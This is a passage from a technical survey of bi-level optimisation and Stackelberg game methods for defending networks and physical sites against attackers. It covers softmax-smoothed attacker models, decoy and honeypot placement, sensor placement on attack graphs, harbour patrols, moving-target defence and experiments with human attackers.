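An action becomes more likely if a change in the defence raises its value to the attacker by more than the average over the attacker's choices. Computing ∇Q_A doesn't require differentiating the attacker's policy, because that policy is optimal for the attacker and small changes in an optimal policy have no first-order effect on its value. If the defence changes only rewards, ∇Q_A(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of those changes over the rest of the attack. This is why the penalty on pivoting in the four-state network lowered the intruder's value at a rate equal to the expected discounted number of pivots. If the defence changes transitions, each step adds a further term, the derivative of the log transition probability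 multiplied by the attacker's value at the next state.

At y = 8/9 and τ = 0.05, raising y adds 0.90 per unit to the decoy's worth and nothing to the other routes. The attacker tries the decoy a third of the time, so the average worth of its routes rises by 0.30 per unit and the decoy's advantage over that average rises by 0.60. The log probability of trying the decoy therefore grows at a rate of 0.60/0.05 = 12. Since the defender gets 0.90 if the attacker tries the decoy and 0 otherwise, the second term is 1/3 × 12 × 0.90 = 3.6. Subtracting the cost of 0.1 per unit gives a hypergradient of 3.5, so the defender should raise y.

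General bi-level methods compute how the follower's reply changes by inverting a matrix of second derivatives, which requires a lot of computation and is often unstable. The softmax formula does not need this matrix. *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) is another early paper that uses a softmax follower in this way. This kind of work is called bi-level reinforcement learning because the follower, and often the leader too, learns from sampled experience.

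The choice to place a sensor or not is binary, so it has no gradient. A defender can instead let each sensor be active with probability x(s), redrawing its status at every step, and follow the gradient in those probabilities. The result is a good design for sensors that switch on and off at random, but rounding the probabilities to get fixed sensors can change the attacker's route.

### How far the smoothed attacker can mislead the defender

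Smoothing reduces the attacker's reward only slightly. With |A| actions, the entropy bonus is between 0 and τ log|A| per step, so it totals at most τ log|A|/(1 − γ) over the whole attack. The softmax policy maximises reward plus bonus, so its reward alone can fall short of the best policy's by at most this amount. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same limit on entropy to show that the smoothed policy is nearly optimal for the planner. In the four-state network, where the attacker never has more than two actions and γ is 0.8, a temperature of 1 point reduces the attacker's 45 points by at most 3.5.

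The bound doesn't cover the defender's payoff. Suppose y = 0.90 in the six-node network. A rational attacker goes for the decoy every time, and the defender gets 0.90 before costs. A softmax attacker with τ = 0.05 tries the decoy only 38% of the time, and the defender gets 0.34. Smoothing therefore lowers the defender's payoff by 0.56, but the attacker's by only 0.006. The smoothed model can also overestimate the defender's payoff. At y = 0.88 it predicts 0.27, although a rational attacker ignores the decoy.

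Lowering the temperature narrows the range of y in which the two attackers differ, but they still differ at the tie. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, prove that as τ goes to zero the softmax policy converges to the attacker's best response with the highest entropy, weighting each state's entropy by how often the attacker visits it. At y = 8/9 an attacker using this best response divides its attempts equally among B, C and the decoy, so the defender gets 0.30, between its payoffs under strong and weak tie-breaking.

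The entropy bonus also makes the result depend on how finely the modeller divides up the attack. Suppose B offers two interchangeable exploits that lead to T instead of one. The second exploit doesn't help a rational attacker. For the softmax attacker with τ = 0.05, it adds 0.05 × log 2 ≈ 0.035 to the value of B, so the decoy must now look worth 0.920 instead of 0.889 to match the route through B. A modeller should therefore merge equivalent exploits before smoothing.

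One can also design for a rational attacker and then test the design against softmax attackers. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that, in such a test on a 6 × 6 grid, the defender's payoff was close to the best available to someone who knew the temperature. The test used an interior-point solution, which stays away from the edge of the set of optimal designs. This is the same precaution as setting y somewhat above the threshold. Experiments are needed to determine whether human attackers resemble softmax attackers.

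### What the convergence theorems promise

Thoma and colleagues prove that their method, Hyper Policy Gradient Descent, approaches a stationary point, where the hypergradient is zero. After T updates, the expected squared norm of the hypergradient is at most proportional to 1/√T, provided the attacker's policy is close enough to the softmax optimum at every update. Making the hypergradient ten times smaller can therefore take 10,000 times as many updates. The constants in such bounds can grow as the temperature τ falls, because the hypergradient contains the factor 1/τ.

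A stationary point may be a poor defence. In the decoy example with τ = 0.05 and a cost of 0.1 per unit of y, the hypergradient is positive only if y is above about 0.65. Below that, the attacker tries the decoy so rarely that making it slightly more attractive gains the defender less than it costs. A search that starts at y = 0.50 therefore moves down to y = 0 and stops there with a payoff of about 0. One that starts at 0.70 moves up to y = 1, the highest value allowed, where the payoff is 0.61.

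Higher temperatures make it easier to escape such traps. At τ = 0.2, the hypergradient at y = 0.50 is about 0.18, so the search climbs to y = 1. If the defender then lowers the temperature to 0.01 and continues, the search settles at about y = 0.97. Against a rational attacker, this strategy gives the defender 0.80, close to the optimum of 0.811, and leaves a margin above the threshold.

Zeng and colleagues use a gradual reduction of this kind in an algorithm that updates the defence and the attacker's policy in a single loop. They prove that it reaches a stationary point of the original, unsmoothed problem, in which the attacker breaks ties by choosing the most random best response. But their bound on the number of samples grows with the tenth power of the required accuracy, compared with the third power at a fixed temperature. The guarantee is also weak for the decoy, because without a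 cost on y the unsmoothed payoff has zero slope everywhere except at the threshold, so almost every design is stationary. Still, in their experiments, a variant with a fixed temperature reached worse solutions to the original problem.

Thoma and colleagues saw a similar trap in a simulation. A follower walks through four connected rooms towards one of two goals, chosen at random, and takes a random step a third of the time. The leader earns 1 whenever the follower passes a marked cell, and can penalise other cells, which reduces its own payoff. Their method, which estimates the hypergradient from sampled walks, steered the follower through the marked cell on the way to the goal that needed large changes to the design. A method using the exact hypergradient and one that only compared payoffs at nearby designs succeeded only for the other goal. Thoma and colleagues attribute the difference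 to the noise in their estimates, which let the search escape a local optimum.

### Estimating the gradient from attacks

The formula for ∇log π compares each action with the average over the alternatives. To estimate this comparison from samples, Thoma and colleagues need attacks that start in the same state with different actions, and they assume a simulator that can produce them. Observed attacks rarely include such pairs, especially if the temperature is low and the attacker nearly always takes the same action.

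Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, remove the need for pairs. In each state, the second term of the hypergradient is the covariance between Q_D and ∇Q_A, divided by τ. A covariance can be computed by subtracting the average from either quantity alone. Kudo and colleagues subtract it from Q_D rather than from ∇Q_A, so each observed attack gives an estimate by itself. In the decoy example, the defender's payoff from the decoy is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 above average, and 1/3 × 0.60 × 0.90/0.05 again gives 3.6.

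They tested this in a similar four-room world with 104 cells, using only 100 sampled walks per update and temperatures between 0.001 and 0.005. Their method did better than the earlier ones at every temperature. At 0.001, the earlier methods got stuck where the leader places no penalties, the same trap as removing the decoy. Those methods estimated the follower's reaction so poorly that the cost of the penalties dominated the gradient.

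In a second test, the leader also acts at every step. It earns a point each time the follower moves from a state S to a state A. At A, the leader can treat the follower well, which sends it on a detour that earns the leader nothing, or harm it, which sends it straight back to S. The leader would like to harm the follower often, but a follower who expects too much harm avoids A. Kudo and colleagues' method treated the follower well 53% of the time, and the follower kept moving to A. Methods that ignored how the follower adapts to the leader treated it well only about 40% of the time, and the follower avoided A on about half of its moves from S.

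All of this assumes that the leader knows the follower's rewards. In *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (November 2026), Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues drop that assumption and infer the rewards from observed behaviour. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards under which the observed policy would be optimal. Many different rewards usually fit. An intruder who goes through B to T may want T, or may want only a foothold on B and carry on because the next step carries no penalty. If the defender hardened the step from B to T, only the first intruder would change route, so a hypergradient based on the wrong reward can point the wrong way.

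Kusaka and colleagues resolve the ambiguity in the attacker's reward by using the defender's updates. Each update changes the transitions, and the attacker's new response rules out some of the rewards that fitted its earlier behaviour. They prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the defences are varied enough, combining the estimates from successive updates recovers the true reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect the hypergradient. In a task with eight heated zones in a building, combining the estimates kept the gradient's size near 10, while a single estimate produced gradients of about 10 million and a much worse design.

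Kusaka and colleagues' method even beat a version that knew the true rewards. They say the smoother rewards it inferred kept it out of a local optimum that trapped the other version. The results are averages over three or five training runs. The method needs a simulator or a known transition model, and it assumes that the follower learns a best response to every new design. A building's control system may do that, but a network's defender would rarely see the same intruder adapt to dozens of successive defences.

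### Penalties instead of derivatives

Another family of methods lets the search choose the attacker's policy too, and charges for any policy that isn't a best response. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, maximise, in the notation used here,

V_D(x, π) − λ [ max over π′ of V_A(x, π′) − V_A(x, π) ]

over x and π together. The bracket is the amount the attacker gives up by following π, and the constant λ sets the price. The derivative of the bracket with respect to x needs only the attacker's best policy and the current π, with no second derivatives. Shen and colleagues contrast this with PARL, a method published by Chakraborty and colleagues at about the same time, which uses second derivatives and assumes a strongly convex inner problem. An attacker's value doesn't have that property as a function of its policy.

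The decoy example shows how much depends on λ. Let p be the probability that the attacker tries the decoy instead of B, with the same cost of 0.1 per unit of y.

- With λ = 0.05, the best solution is y = 0 and p = 1, a worthless decoy that the attacker tries anyway.
- With λ = 1, the best solution is y = 8/9 and p = 1, which is correct under strong tie-breaking. A search that starts with no decoy and p = 0 reaches it.
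- With λ = 10, the best solution is the same, but a search from that starting point never leaves it, because the first small move towards the decoy costs more in penalties than it gains.

Shen and colleagues prove that a good solution of the penalised problem is also good for a relaxed version of the original, in which the attacker may fall short of its best value by δ. This requires λ to grow in proportion to 1/δ, and their bound on the number of iterations grows with λ. They also propose a second penalty, which measures the attacker's shortfall state by state, and for which λ needs to grow only in proportion to 1/√δ.

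Later work has mostly reduced the amount of data needed. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses a penalty method whose sample requirement, according to Zeng and colleagues, grows with the cube of the accuracy. Zheng, King and Lu (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games*, obtain the same rate when the inner problem is a zero-sum game. This might be the case for a designer who expects an intruder and a response team to compete on the finished network.

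Two more papers extend the theory to larger state spaces. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) covers continuous actions by replacing the sum in the softmax value with an integral. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows continuous states and unknown transition probabilities, but it requires that the leader can restart the process at will. As in Zeng and colleagues' work, its leader changes only the rewards, so the theory fits decoy values and added costs but not sensors or patrols.

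*Disciplined Bilevel Programming*, the modelling tool from October 2026, smooths the optimality conditions of the inner problem instead of the attacker's behaviour. The user describes both levels in a few lines of Python. If the inner problem is convex, the software replaces it with its optimality conditions and relaxes one of them, complementary slackness, by a small gap. It solves the result with a general nonlinear solver, then repeats with smaller gaps. An attacker's MDP is convex when written over occupancy measures, so the approach should suit problems with added costs, although a nonlinear solver may stop at a local optimum.

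The gap must be very small before the defender uses the solution. In the decoy example, if the attacker may fall short of optimal by 0.05, the best relaxed solution is y = 0.833, with a predicted defender payoff of 0.82. A rational attacker would ignore this decoy, and the defender would lose the 0.083 it put into it.

### Searching over attack policies

In their work on decoys, Ma and colleagues search over attack policies and then recover the decoy values. They assume that the defender has already chosen the decoy sites and must assign each a positive value. Their lemma shows that the defender's value then depends only on the attack policy. The problem is to find the policy that most often ends at a decoy, among those the defender can make optimal for the attacker using decoy values and action penalties within the defender's budget.

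The algorithm alternates between two steps. The first uses a softmax formula with the defender's rewards to shift the attack policy towards actions that lead to decoys. The attacker may have no reason to follow the shifted policy, since it still wants the real targets, so the second step projects the policy back onto the achievable set by inverse reinforcement learning. This step treats the shifted policy as an expert's observed behaviour and looks for decoy values and penalties, within the budget, that bring the attacker's paths closest to the expert's. The algorithm stops when the defender's value hardly changes. The achievable set isn't convex, so the result is only a local optimum, and Ma and colleagues suggest trying several starting policies.

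The simulations test the method on a small probabilistic attack graph and on grids in which a robot tries to reach target cells without entering cells with sensors. The robot slips sideways 20% of the time. The table gives the attacker's probability of reaching a real target.

| Test | No decoy values | Decoys | Decoys and action penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack graph | 60.33% | 8.63% | not tested |
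| 6 × 6 grid, first pair of sites | 98.98% | 9.9% | 8.6% |
| 6 × 6 grid, second pair of sites | 98.97% | 3.99% | 0.286% |
| 10 × 10 grid | 82.43% | 5.1% | not tested |

On the 6 × 6 grid, moving the decoys reduced the attacker's success more than adding penalties at the first pair of sites did. But the method can't choose the sites. Ma and colleagues suggest trying every combination, which soon becomes impractical as the number of candidate sites grows. They leave open whether adding sites has diminishing returns, which would justify a greedy method.

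Ma and colleagues measure the reductions from optimised decoys against having no decoys, and report no comparison with a simple rule, such as dividing the budget equally, or with an exact solver. An equal split might have done well, since on the attack graph their method gave both decoys the same value, 1.313. Different starting policies led to similar values for the defender, which is reassuring but doesn't show that those values are close to the optimum.

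The results also depend on how high a decoy's value can be before an attacker stops believing it. On the 6 × 6 grid, where a real target is worth 1, the method gave the first pair of decoys values of 2.016 and 1.826, while values of 1.141 and 1.0 were enough at the second pair of sites. An attacker who finds a machine that looks twice as valuable as the real database may become suspicious, and the model does not account for this.

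The 6 × 6 grid took 22.5 seconds on a desktop workstation and the 10 × 10 grid took 186 seconds, so 2.8 times as many cells took about eight times as long. If the time kept growing at this rate, a network with 1,000 states would take about six hours. Two grids are too few to establish the rate, and Ma and colleagues note that the number and position of the decoys also affect the running time.

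## Case studies on attack graphs, networks and patrols

Ma and colleagues tested their decoys on invented networks. Other researchers start from real systems or data, such as a robot with known vulnerabilities, a public database of software flaws or the map of a harbour. All of these studies test the defence only against the attacker in the model, so the results show how much the defender gains from optimisation if the graph and payoffs are right, but not whether they are right.

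### Two robots and a vulnerable web service

Kouam and Rass apply their sensor model to three attack graphs. Two come from security assessments of industrial robots: MARA, a modular arm (9 nodes and 9 edges), and MiR100, a mobile robot that moves goods in factories and warehouses (16 nodes and 24 edges). The third describes Unguard, a demonstration web service that the software company Dynatrace built with deliberate security holes (33 nodes and 57 edges).

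In the experiments, the attacker has a 2/3 chance of completing each step before the defender returns, so a route of n steps succeeds with probability (2/3)ⁿ. This is 44% for two steps and 13% for five. The defender assumes the attacker is equally likely to start at any node except the targets.

With five sensors on MiR100, the optimal placement leaves the attacker a success probability of 0.025. If the defender instead places the sensors assuming that the attacker takes a shortest path, the probability is 0.167. On Unguard, the two probabilities are 0.09 and 0.275. Random placement on MiR100 gave the attacker, on average, about twice the success probability of optimal placement.

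The 0.025 for MiR100 is lower than the model seems to allow. If any route to a target stays open, the last node before the target has no sensor, and an attacker who starts there succeeds with probability 2/3. MiR100 has twelve non-target nodes, so this start alone adds 0.056 to the average success probability. Perhaps the experiment used a different starting distribution. The 0.167 fits the description, since it equals the contribution of three such nodes. The nearly sevenfold gain on MiR100 is therefore less certain than the threefold gain on Unguard.

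Kouam and Rass computed separate designs for attackers who are informed, uninformed or misled about the sensors. On MiR100, all three designs put the sensors on the same nodes. Many starting points offer only one route. Node 15 lies on every path from the first entry point to three of the four targets, and the fourth entry point has a single route to its target. Detours are unattractive because each extra step cuts the attacker's remaining chance of success by a third. In most positions the attacker therefore has one best action whatever it believes about the sensors, and Kouam and Rass think this is probably why the designs agree.

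Unguard has no such bottleneck. An attacker can go through the Redis database, inject commands into a database query, bypass a proxy, or trick a server into sending requests on its behalf, and each approach has parallel sub-routes. The attacker's beliefs about the sensors now affect its choice of route, and the three designs differ. The shortest-path rule hardly improves with more sensors, because the attacker moves to a parallel route. The optimal placement covers components that several routes share, such as a MariaDB database, and lowers the attacker's chance of success from about 0.375 with one sensor to 0.09 with five.

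Whether these gains would carry over to the real service depends on how well the graph matches it. An AI tool produced Unguard's graph by exploring the service with autonomous agents. Different agents produce different graphs, and Kouam and Rass chose one agent's graph. They also edited the original graphs so that targets with onward links became ordinary nodes. A missing route can make a defence look much better than it is. If the model of the six-node network omitted the route through C, a single sensor on B would appear to cut the attacker's chance from 0.80 to 0.35, but it would actually change nothing.

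### What the attacker believes about the sensors

The informed attacker is the one from the basic two-level problem. The uninformed attacker knows only the number of sensors, h, so it assumes that each of the n possible places has a sensor with probability h/n. If every node except the targets is a possible place, each extra step reduces this attacker's expected payoff by the same factor, so it takes a shortest route. The defender computes the attacker's plan once and then tries every placement against it.

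The third attacker has beliefs that the defender has influenced, for example by leaking configuration details. The defender can't see these beliefs but knows the Dirichlet distribution they come from. This distribution generates random lists of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. Each number is the attacker's estimate of the chance that a particular place has a sensor. The defender samples lists from the distribution, computes the attacker's best plan for each, and picks the sensor placement that gives the attacker the lowest average success over the sample.

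Under Kouam and Rass's formula, 738 samples are enough to estimate the average for one placement, fixed before sampling, to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The same reasoning requires about 3,040 samples for the estimate to hold at once for all 98,280 ways of putting five sensors on Unguard.

The probabilities that the attacker assigns to sensor locations add up to 1 however many sensors there are, so an attacker facing five sensors plans as if there were only one on average. Kouam and Rass deliberately model this misperception, but it makes the attacker easier to stop.

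They also prove that the belief-based design never does worse than the Stackelberg design, which is meant for informed attackers. The inequality is correct, but it compares misled attackers facing the belief-based design with an informed attacker facing the Stackelberg design. A misled attacker can never do better than an informed one against the same sensors, so the inequality would hold whatever mistake the attacker makes.

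The comparison is incomplete, as an example on the six-node network shows. If the defender has two sensors and has led the attacker to think that B is slightly more likely than C to have one, the attacker goes through C. Any placement of the two sensors that includes one at C then stops the attack.

| Sensors on | Misled attacker's success | Informed attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| B and C (Stackelberg design) | 0 | 0.35 |
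| C and D | 0 | 0.80 |

The two placements are equally good by the belief-based criterion, but if the attacker finds out where the sensors are, the second leaves the attacker 0.45 more than the first does. The Stackelberg design would stop every attacker of the Dirichlet type in this network. To prefer the long route, such an attacker would have to believe that B and C each have a sensor with probability above 0.56, which is impossible because the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

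With only one sensor, the belief-based design has a real advantage. No single visible sensor reduces the informed attacker's 0.80, so the defender loses nothing by putting it where a misled attacker will go. (Kouam and Rass use this case as their example, but they have the attacker choose the route that it believes to be better protected. The argument works once B and C change places.)

On the MARA and Unguard graphs, the Stackelberg design did worse than the belief-based one against misled attackers. Kouam and Rass report no test of the belief-based design against an informed attacker, which would show how much the defender loses if the deception fails. They also print a constraint without its −x(s) term. As printed, it would rule out any sensor one step before a target, but their MiR100 solution has one there, on node 7, so their computation probably didn't use the printed version.

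All three designs use fixed placements and perfect detectors. Kouam and Rass argue that companies need clear instructions and find randomised ones hard to carry out. However, fixed placements can protect less well than randomised ones. In the earlier example, a coin toss between B and C halved the attacker's chance of success to 0.40. Imperfect detectors can also change the attacker's route. If the sensors on B and C each missed half of all intruders, an attack by either short route would succeed with probability 0.40, and the attacker would prefer it to the long route.

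### A patrol boat in New York Harbor

An attacker who watches a moving defence can also choose when to strike. Vorobeychik and Singh model one boat that protects five targets in Newark Bay and New York Harbor. A graph specifies which moves the boat can make in one step, and the two most valuable targets have no direct link. At each step the attacker sees the boat's position and knows the probabilities of its next move. It can wait, or it can attack one target and end the game. The attacker gets the target's value unless the boat moves to that target, in which case it gets nothing.

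When the boat is at one of the two most valuable targets, an attack on the other is certain to succeed. How long the attacker will wait for that moment depends on its discount factor. Vorobeychik and Singh give both sides the same discount factor and try 0.1, 0.75 and 0.999. Waiting ten steps reduces the prize's value to the attacker by about 1% at 0.999, while waiting a single step reduces it by 90% at 0.1.

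They also vary the attacker's aversion to risk by replacing each of the attacker's payoffs u with 1 − e^(−αu). The defender's payoffs don't change, so the game becomes general-sum. With a larger α, a valuable target appeals to the attacker only slightly more than a moderate one. Suppose one target is worth 1 and an attack on it succeeds half the time, while another is worth 0.5 and an attack on it succeeds 80% of the time. A risk-neutral attacker compares 0.50 with 0.40 and chooses the first. With α = 5, the comparison is about 0.50 against 0.73, and the attacker chooses the second.

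In the computed patrols, the boat spreads its visits over more targets as the attacker becomes more risk-averse. Vorobeychik and Singh explain that uncertainty deters a risk-averse attacker, so the defender gains by creating more of it. The effect weakens as the players become more patient, because a patient attacker can avoid the risk by waiting until the boat is at one of the two main targets.

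The study describes how the best patrol changes but does not measure how much the defender gains over a simpler patrol or an actual one. It uses a real map with illustrative target values, and the patrol is the best only among stationary ones.

### Changing the system instead of watching it

In moving-target defence, the attacker tries to predict the state of the system rather than the position of a guard. *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (Li, Shen and Zheng, 2020) studies a web application with four possible configurations (PHP or Python, with MySQL or PostgreSQL). For each configuration, the defender chooses the probability that each of the four comes next and the time until the next move. A move costs between 4 and 12 units, and refreshing the current configuration costs 2. The attacker knows the previous configuration but not the current one, and picks one attack method to use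 until the next move.

The attacker is one of three types, with prior probabilities of 0.15, 0.35 and 0.5, and can attack the programming languages, the databases or both. The payoffs come from severity scores that the US National Vulnerability Database assigned to software flaws between January 2013 and August 2016. Impact scores represent the defender's losses, and exploitability scores determine how long an attack takes.

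The attacker maximises only its reward in the current period. In this model, planning further ahead would not increase its total reward, because its attacks don't affect later configurations and the defender regains control of the system at every move or refresh. Only the defender controls the transitions, so it can use a form of value iteration that solves one small bi-level problem for each configuration and period length. Li, Shen and Zheng prove that this method converges to a nearly optimal policy. The assumption that the defender regains control would fail if an intruder kept a foothold across moves.

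Li, Shen and Zheng compare their policy with uniformly random moves and with an earlier Stackelberg strategy whose probabilities ignore the current configuration. Their policy had the lowest cost, but part of its advantage over the earlier strategy seems to come from how they computed that strategy. When moving costs have a medium weight, their policy settles permanently on PHP with PostgreSQL. The earlier strategy could reach the same long-run cost by always choosing that configuration, so an exact solver should find no difference in long-run cost in this range. They acknowledge that the solver for the earlier strategy approximated the moving costs inaccurately.

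The timing results have a similar limitation. Unless the cost of moving was very low, all three strategies used the longest period allowed, 2.6 time units, so the researchers' limit determined the answer. The relative size of the two kinds of cost is also an assumption, since there is no natural way to convert a severity score into the same units as the cost of switching databases. Li, Shen and Zheng therefore try a range of weights.

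*Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* gives up the best commitment for faster computation. In every round, the defender protects one of K devices and the attacker attacks one. The defender's probabilities depend on both sides' choices in the previous round, so the attacker faces an MDP with K² states. The integer program for the best commitment needs K³ binary variables, or 3,375 for 15 devices.

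A zero-determinant strategy, which William Press and Freeman Dyson introduced in 2012 for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, avoids this program. It forces the long-run average payoffs u_D and u_A of the two sides to satisfy a linear equation,

a u_D + b u_A + c = 0,

whatever the attacker does. The attacker can then only choose a point on this line, and the defender picks the line so that the attacker's favourite point is also good for the defender. Computing such a strategy takes a number of operations proportional to K³. It can't beat the best commitment, because it is itself one of the available commitments. In simulations of a network of connected devices, the defender's payoff was slightly lower than under the best commitment, and equal to it for some settings. The time needed for the integer program grew much faster with the number of devices.

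The paper's existence condition limits where the method applies. When an attack on an unprotected device succeeds, the defender and the attacker each receive a payoff, and for all but two devices this pair of payoffs must lie exactly on the chosen line. If there are five or more devices, the two sides' payoffs must therefore be linearly related for at least three of them. The defender must also know which device the attacker chose in the previous round, and a real defender may not learn of a successful attack so quickly.

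### Honeypots in a network that keeps changing

An Active Directory attack graph gains a link when someone signs in to a computer, because their credentials stay in its memory and an intruder on that computer can use them to take over the account. The link disappears after the user signs off. Ngo (2026), in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, studies where to put a limited number of honeypots, decoys that end the attack when the intruder touches them. Goel and colleagues instead blocked links in such networks, but administrators may refuse to remove a permission that the business needs.

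Ngo also distinguishes attackers by what they can see. A simple attacker doesn't recognise honeypots and picks at random among the shortest routes to the domain administrator's account. This has some basis in practice, since BloodHound, a widely used tool for mapping these networks, suggests the shortest route by default. A competent attacker recognises every honeypot and fails only if no route avoids them all. For each entry point, the defender wants to minimise

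φ R + (1 − φ) × (shortest routes without a honeypot) / (all shortest routes),

where φ is the probability that the attacker is competent, and R is 1 if some route without a honeypot remains and 0 otherwise. The defender can estimate φ from earlier incidents. This objective avoids designing for one type of attacker and hoping that the other doesn't appear.

Ngo's measure ignores the chance that a step fails, so it gives no credit for forcing an attacker onto a harder route. In the six-node network, honeypots on B and C stop every simple attacker, but they score nothing against a competent one because the route through D and E remains open.

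Ngo proves that the defender's problem is NP-hard even against simple attackers when shortest routes can have seven or more steps. Against competent attackers, it is W[1]-hard in the number of honeypots. The exponent in the running time is therefore likely to grow with that number, so even a small budget probably doesn't make the problem easy.

Because links change, a single scan of the network can also mislead the defender. In one of Ngo's examples, an administrator uses one computer regularly and another only now and then. A single scan usually misses the second computer, but an attacker who is already inside can wait for the administrator to sign in there. Honeypot plans that were optimal for one scan performed poorly once the links changed. Ngo therefore writes one integer program that covers several scans and uses clustering to choose representative ones. On a range of Active Directory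 graphs, the attacker's success rate under the resulting plans was close to a lower bound that holds for any fixed plan. The bound applies to the modelled attackers, who follow a route and do not replan after a failed step.

### Sensors that slide along buildings

A rotating surveillance sensor leaves each place unwatched at predictable times. *A Surveillance Evasion Game with Continuous Sensor Redeployment via Bilevel Optimization* (Kim, Pant and colleagues, 2026) studies a drone that flies to a goal while trying to avoid detection. Some sensors see in all directions, and others sweep back and forth. The defender can slide each sensor along the edges of buildings, so its choice is continuous and can be optimised with a gradient method.

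The algorithm alternates between finding the flight path with the lowest total probability of detection, given the sensors, and finding the sensor positions that best detect that path. It stops when no small change improves either the path or the sensor positions. In 500 simulated trials, its sensor positions detected the drone four times as often as random positions did, and the method converged in 96.8% of the trials. Random placement is an easy standard to beat, and Kim and colleagues chose it because they found no directly comparable earlier method.

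The defender's step treats the drone's flight path as fixed, although the drone will change it. In the six-node network, a single sensor updated this way would follow the attacker from B to C and back forever. Kim and colleagues also expect such cycles, so their algorithm restarts from new random positions when it fails to converge. When it does converge, it reaches a local Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by making a small change alone. The best commitment may be different, because it accounts for how the drone would respond to new positions.

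The reported detection rate may also be too high. The planner finds a flight path that is better than nearby ones but not necessarily the best, so a drone with a better planner could escape more often.

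## Experiments with people, field deployments and designs for imperfect attackers

A computer played the attacker in both the case studies and the solver tests. A human attacker may misjudge the odds, know little about the defence, or settle for a plan that is good enough. Economists call these limits bounded rationality. To find out how much they matter to a defender, researchers have run experiments in which paid participants play the attacker.

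### Eight doors and three guards

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, turned the protection of the eight terminals at Los Angeles airport into a game about pirates and treasure. Three pirates each guard one of eight doors, and the player opens one door. The player gains between 1 and 10 points if the door is unguarded and loses between 1 and 10 if it is guarded. The pirates have their own gains and losses for each door. The players, engineering students, started with 8 dollars, won or lost 15 cents per point, and earned about 13 dollars on average. In total, 218 people played 2,960 games.

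Before choosing a door, players saw nothing, 5 or 20 past placements of the guards, or the exact probability of finding a guard at each door. The researchers compared several ways of choosing the guards' probabilities. DOBSS, the algorithm then in use at the airport, computes the best commitment against a perfectly rational attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favour. A maximin defence maximises the payoff the defender is guaranteed whichever door the player opens. The researchers' own method, COBRA, allows for two kinds of error.

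First, COBRA assumes that the player may open any door whose expected payoff is within ε of the best, and plans for the door among these that hurts the defender most. With ε set to 2.5 points, this covered three or four of the eight doors. Second, it assumes that people who have seen little of the defence treat all placements as equally likely, and give up this belief slowly. If the defender uses placement i with probability xᵢ and there are n placements, the player acts as if the probability were

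xᵢ′ = α/n + (1 − α) xᵢ.

Psychologists call this anchoring. A player who has seen nothing of the defence has α = 1, and one who knows it exactly should have α = 0.

In the game where near-ties were most dangerous, the DOBSS defence relied on the player opening a door that gave the defender 0.39 points. Another door was practically as attractive to a rational player but gave the defender −4.57. Even when players knew the exact probabilities, only 12.5% chose a door that gave the defender at least 0.39. The defender lost 2.19 points on average. A maximin defence never loses more than 1.63 on average in that game, and a version of COBRA lost only 0.33.

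The results were less clear in the other games. In one of them, DOBSS beat every other method by a statistically significant margin when players knew the probabilities. The researchers then tried COBRA with α = 0.5 on 40 new players, and it lost 1.35 points, compared with 1.5 for DOBSS. The difference is small, and they had picked the new α after seeing the first result.

In the zero-sum game, DOBSS, maximin and COBRA without anchoring all produce the same defence. Allowing for anchoring significantly improved that defence when players had seen five placements, but the same allowance made it worse when players had seen 20 placements or knew the probabilities.

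Anchoring also explains one set of results poorly. Players who know the exact probabilities have no reason to anchor, yet intermediate values of α gave the best defences against them in all three general-sum games. Pita and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to compare doors when the guards are spread almost evenly. If so, α is a parameter to tune, and a value that suits one game may not suit another.

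### Predicting which door people open

COBRA treats every door within ε of the best as equally possible. The quantal response model instead gives each door a probability that rises with its expected payoff Uᵢ:

qᵢ = exp(λUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λUⱼ).

For a single choice, quantal response is the softmax attacker with temperature 1/λ, used here to describe people instead of to smooth a computation. *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) tested it with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using a similar game with eight gates and three guards. The paper also tested prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities and feel losses more than gains. A defence designed for quantal response gave the defender significantly higher payoffs than COBRA.

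*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, by Pita, John and colleagues, presents MATCH, which limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker makes a mistake, without predicting the attacker's behaviour. For each point the attacker gives up by choosing a worse target, the defender may lose at most β points more than if the attacker had replied as expected. With β = 1, MATCH did better than the quantal response defence in tests on more than 100 sets of payoffs.

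Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, answered with a better prediction. They kept the formula above but replaced the expected payoff with a weighted sum of what the player sees on the screen:

Ûᵢ = w₁ × (probability of a guard) + w₂ × (reward) + w₃ × (penalty).

Fitting the weights to the choices of 33 people in ten games gave w₁ = −9.85, w₂ = 0.37 and w₃ = 0.15. Suppose there are only two doors. The first has a guard 30% of the time, a reward of 4 and a penalty of −3. The second has a guard 50% of the time, a reward of 8 and a penalty of −2. The expected payoffs are 1.9 and 3.0, so a rational player always opens the second door. With λ = 0.76, the value fitted in earlier work, ordinary quantal response predicts that 70% of players open the second door, and the weighted sum predicts 42%. The fitted weights therefore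 imply that people avoid the risk of getting caught more than they would if they maximised expected payoff.

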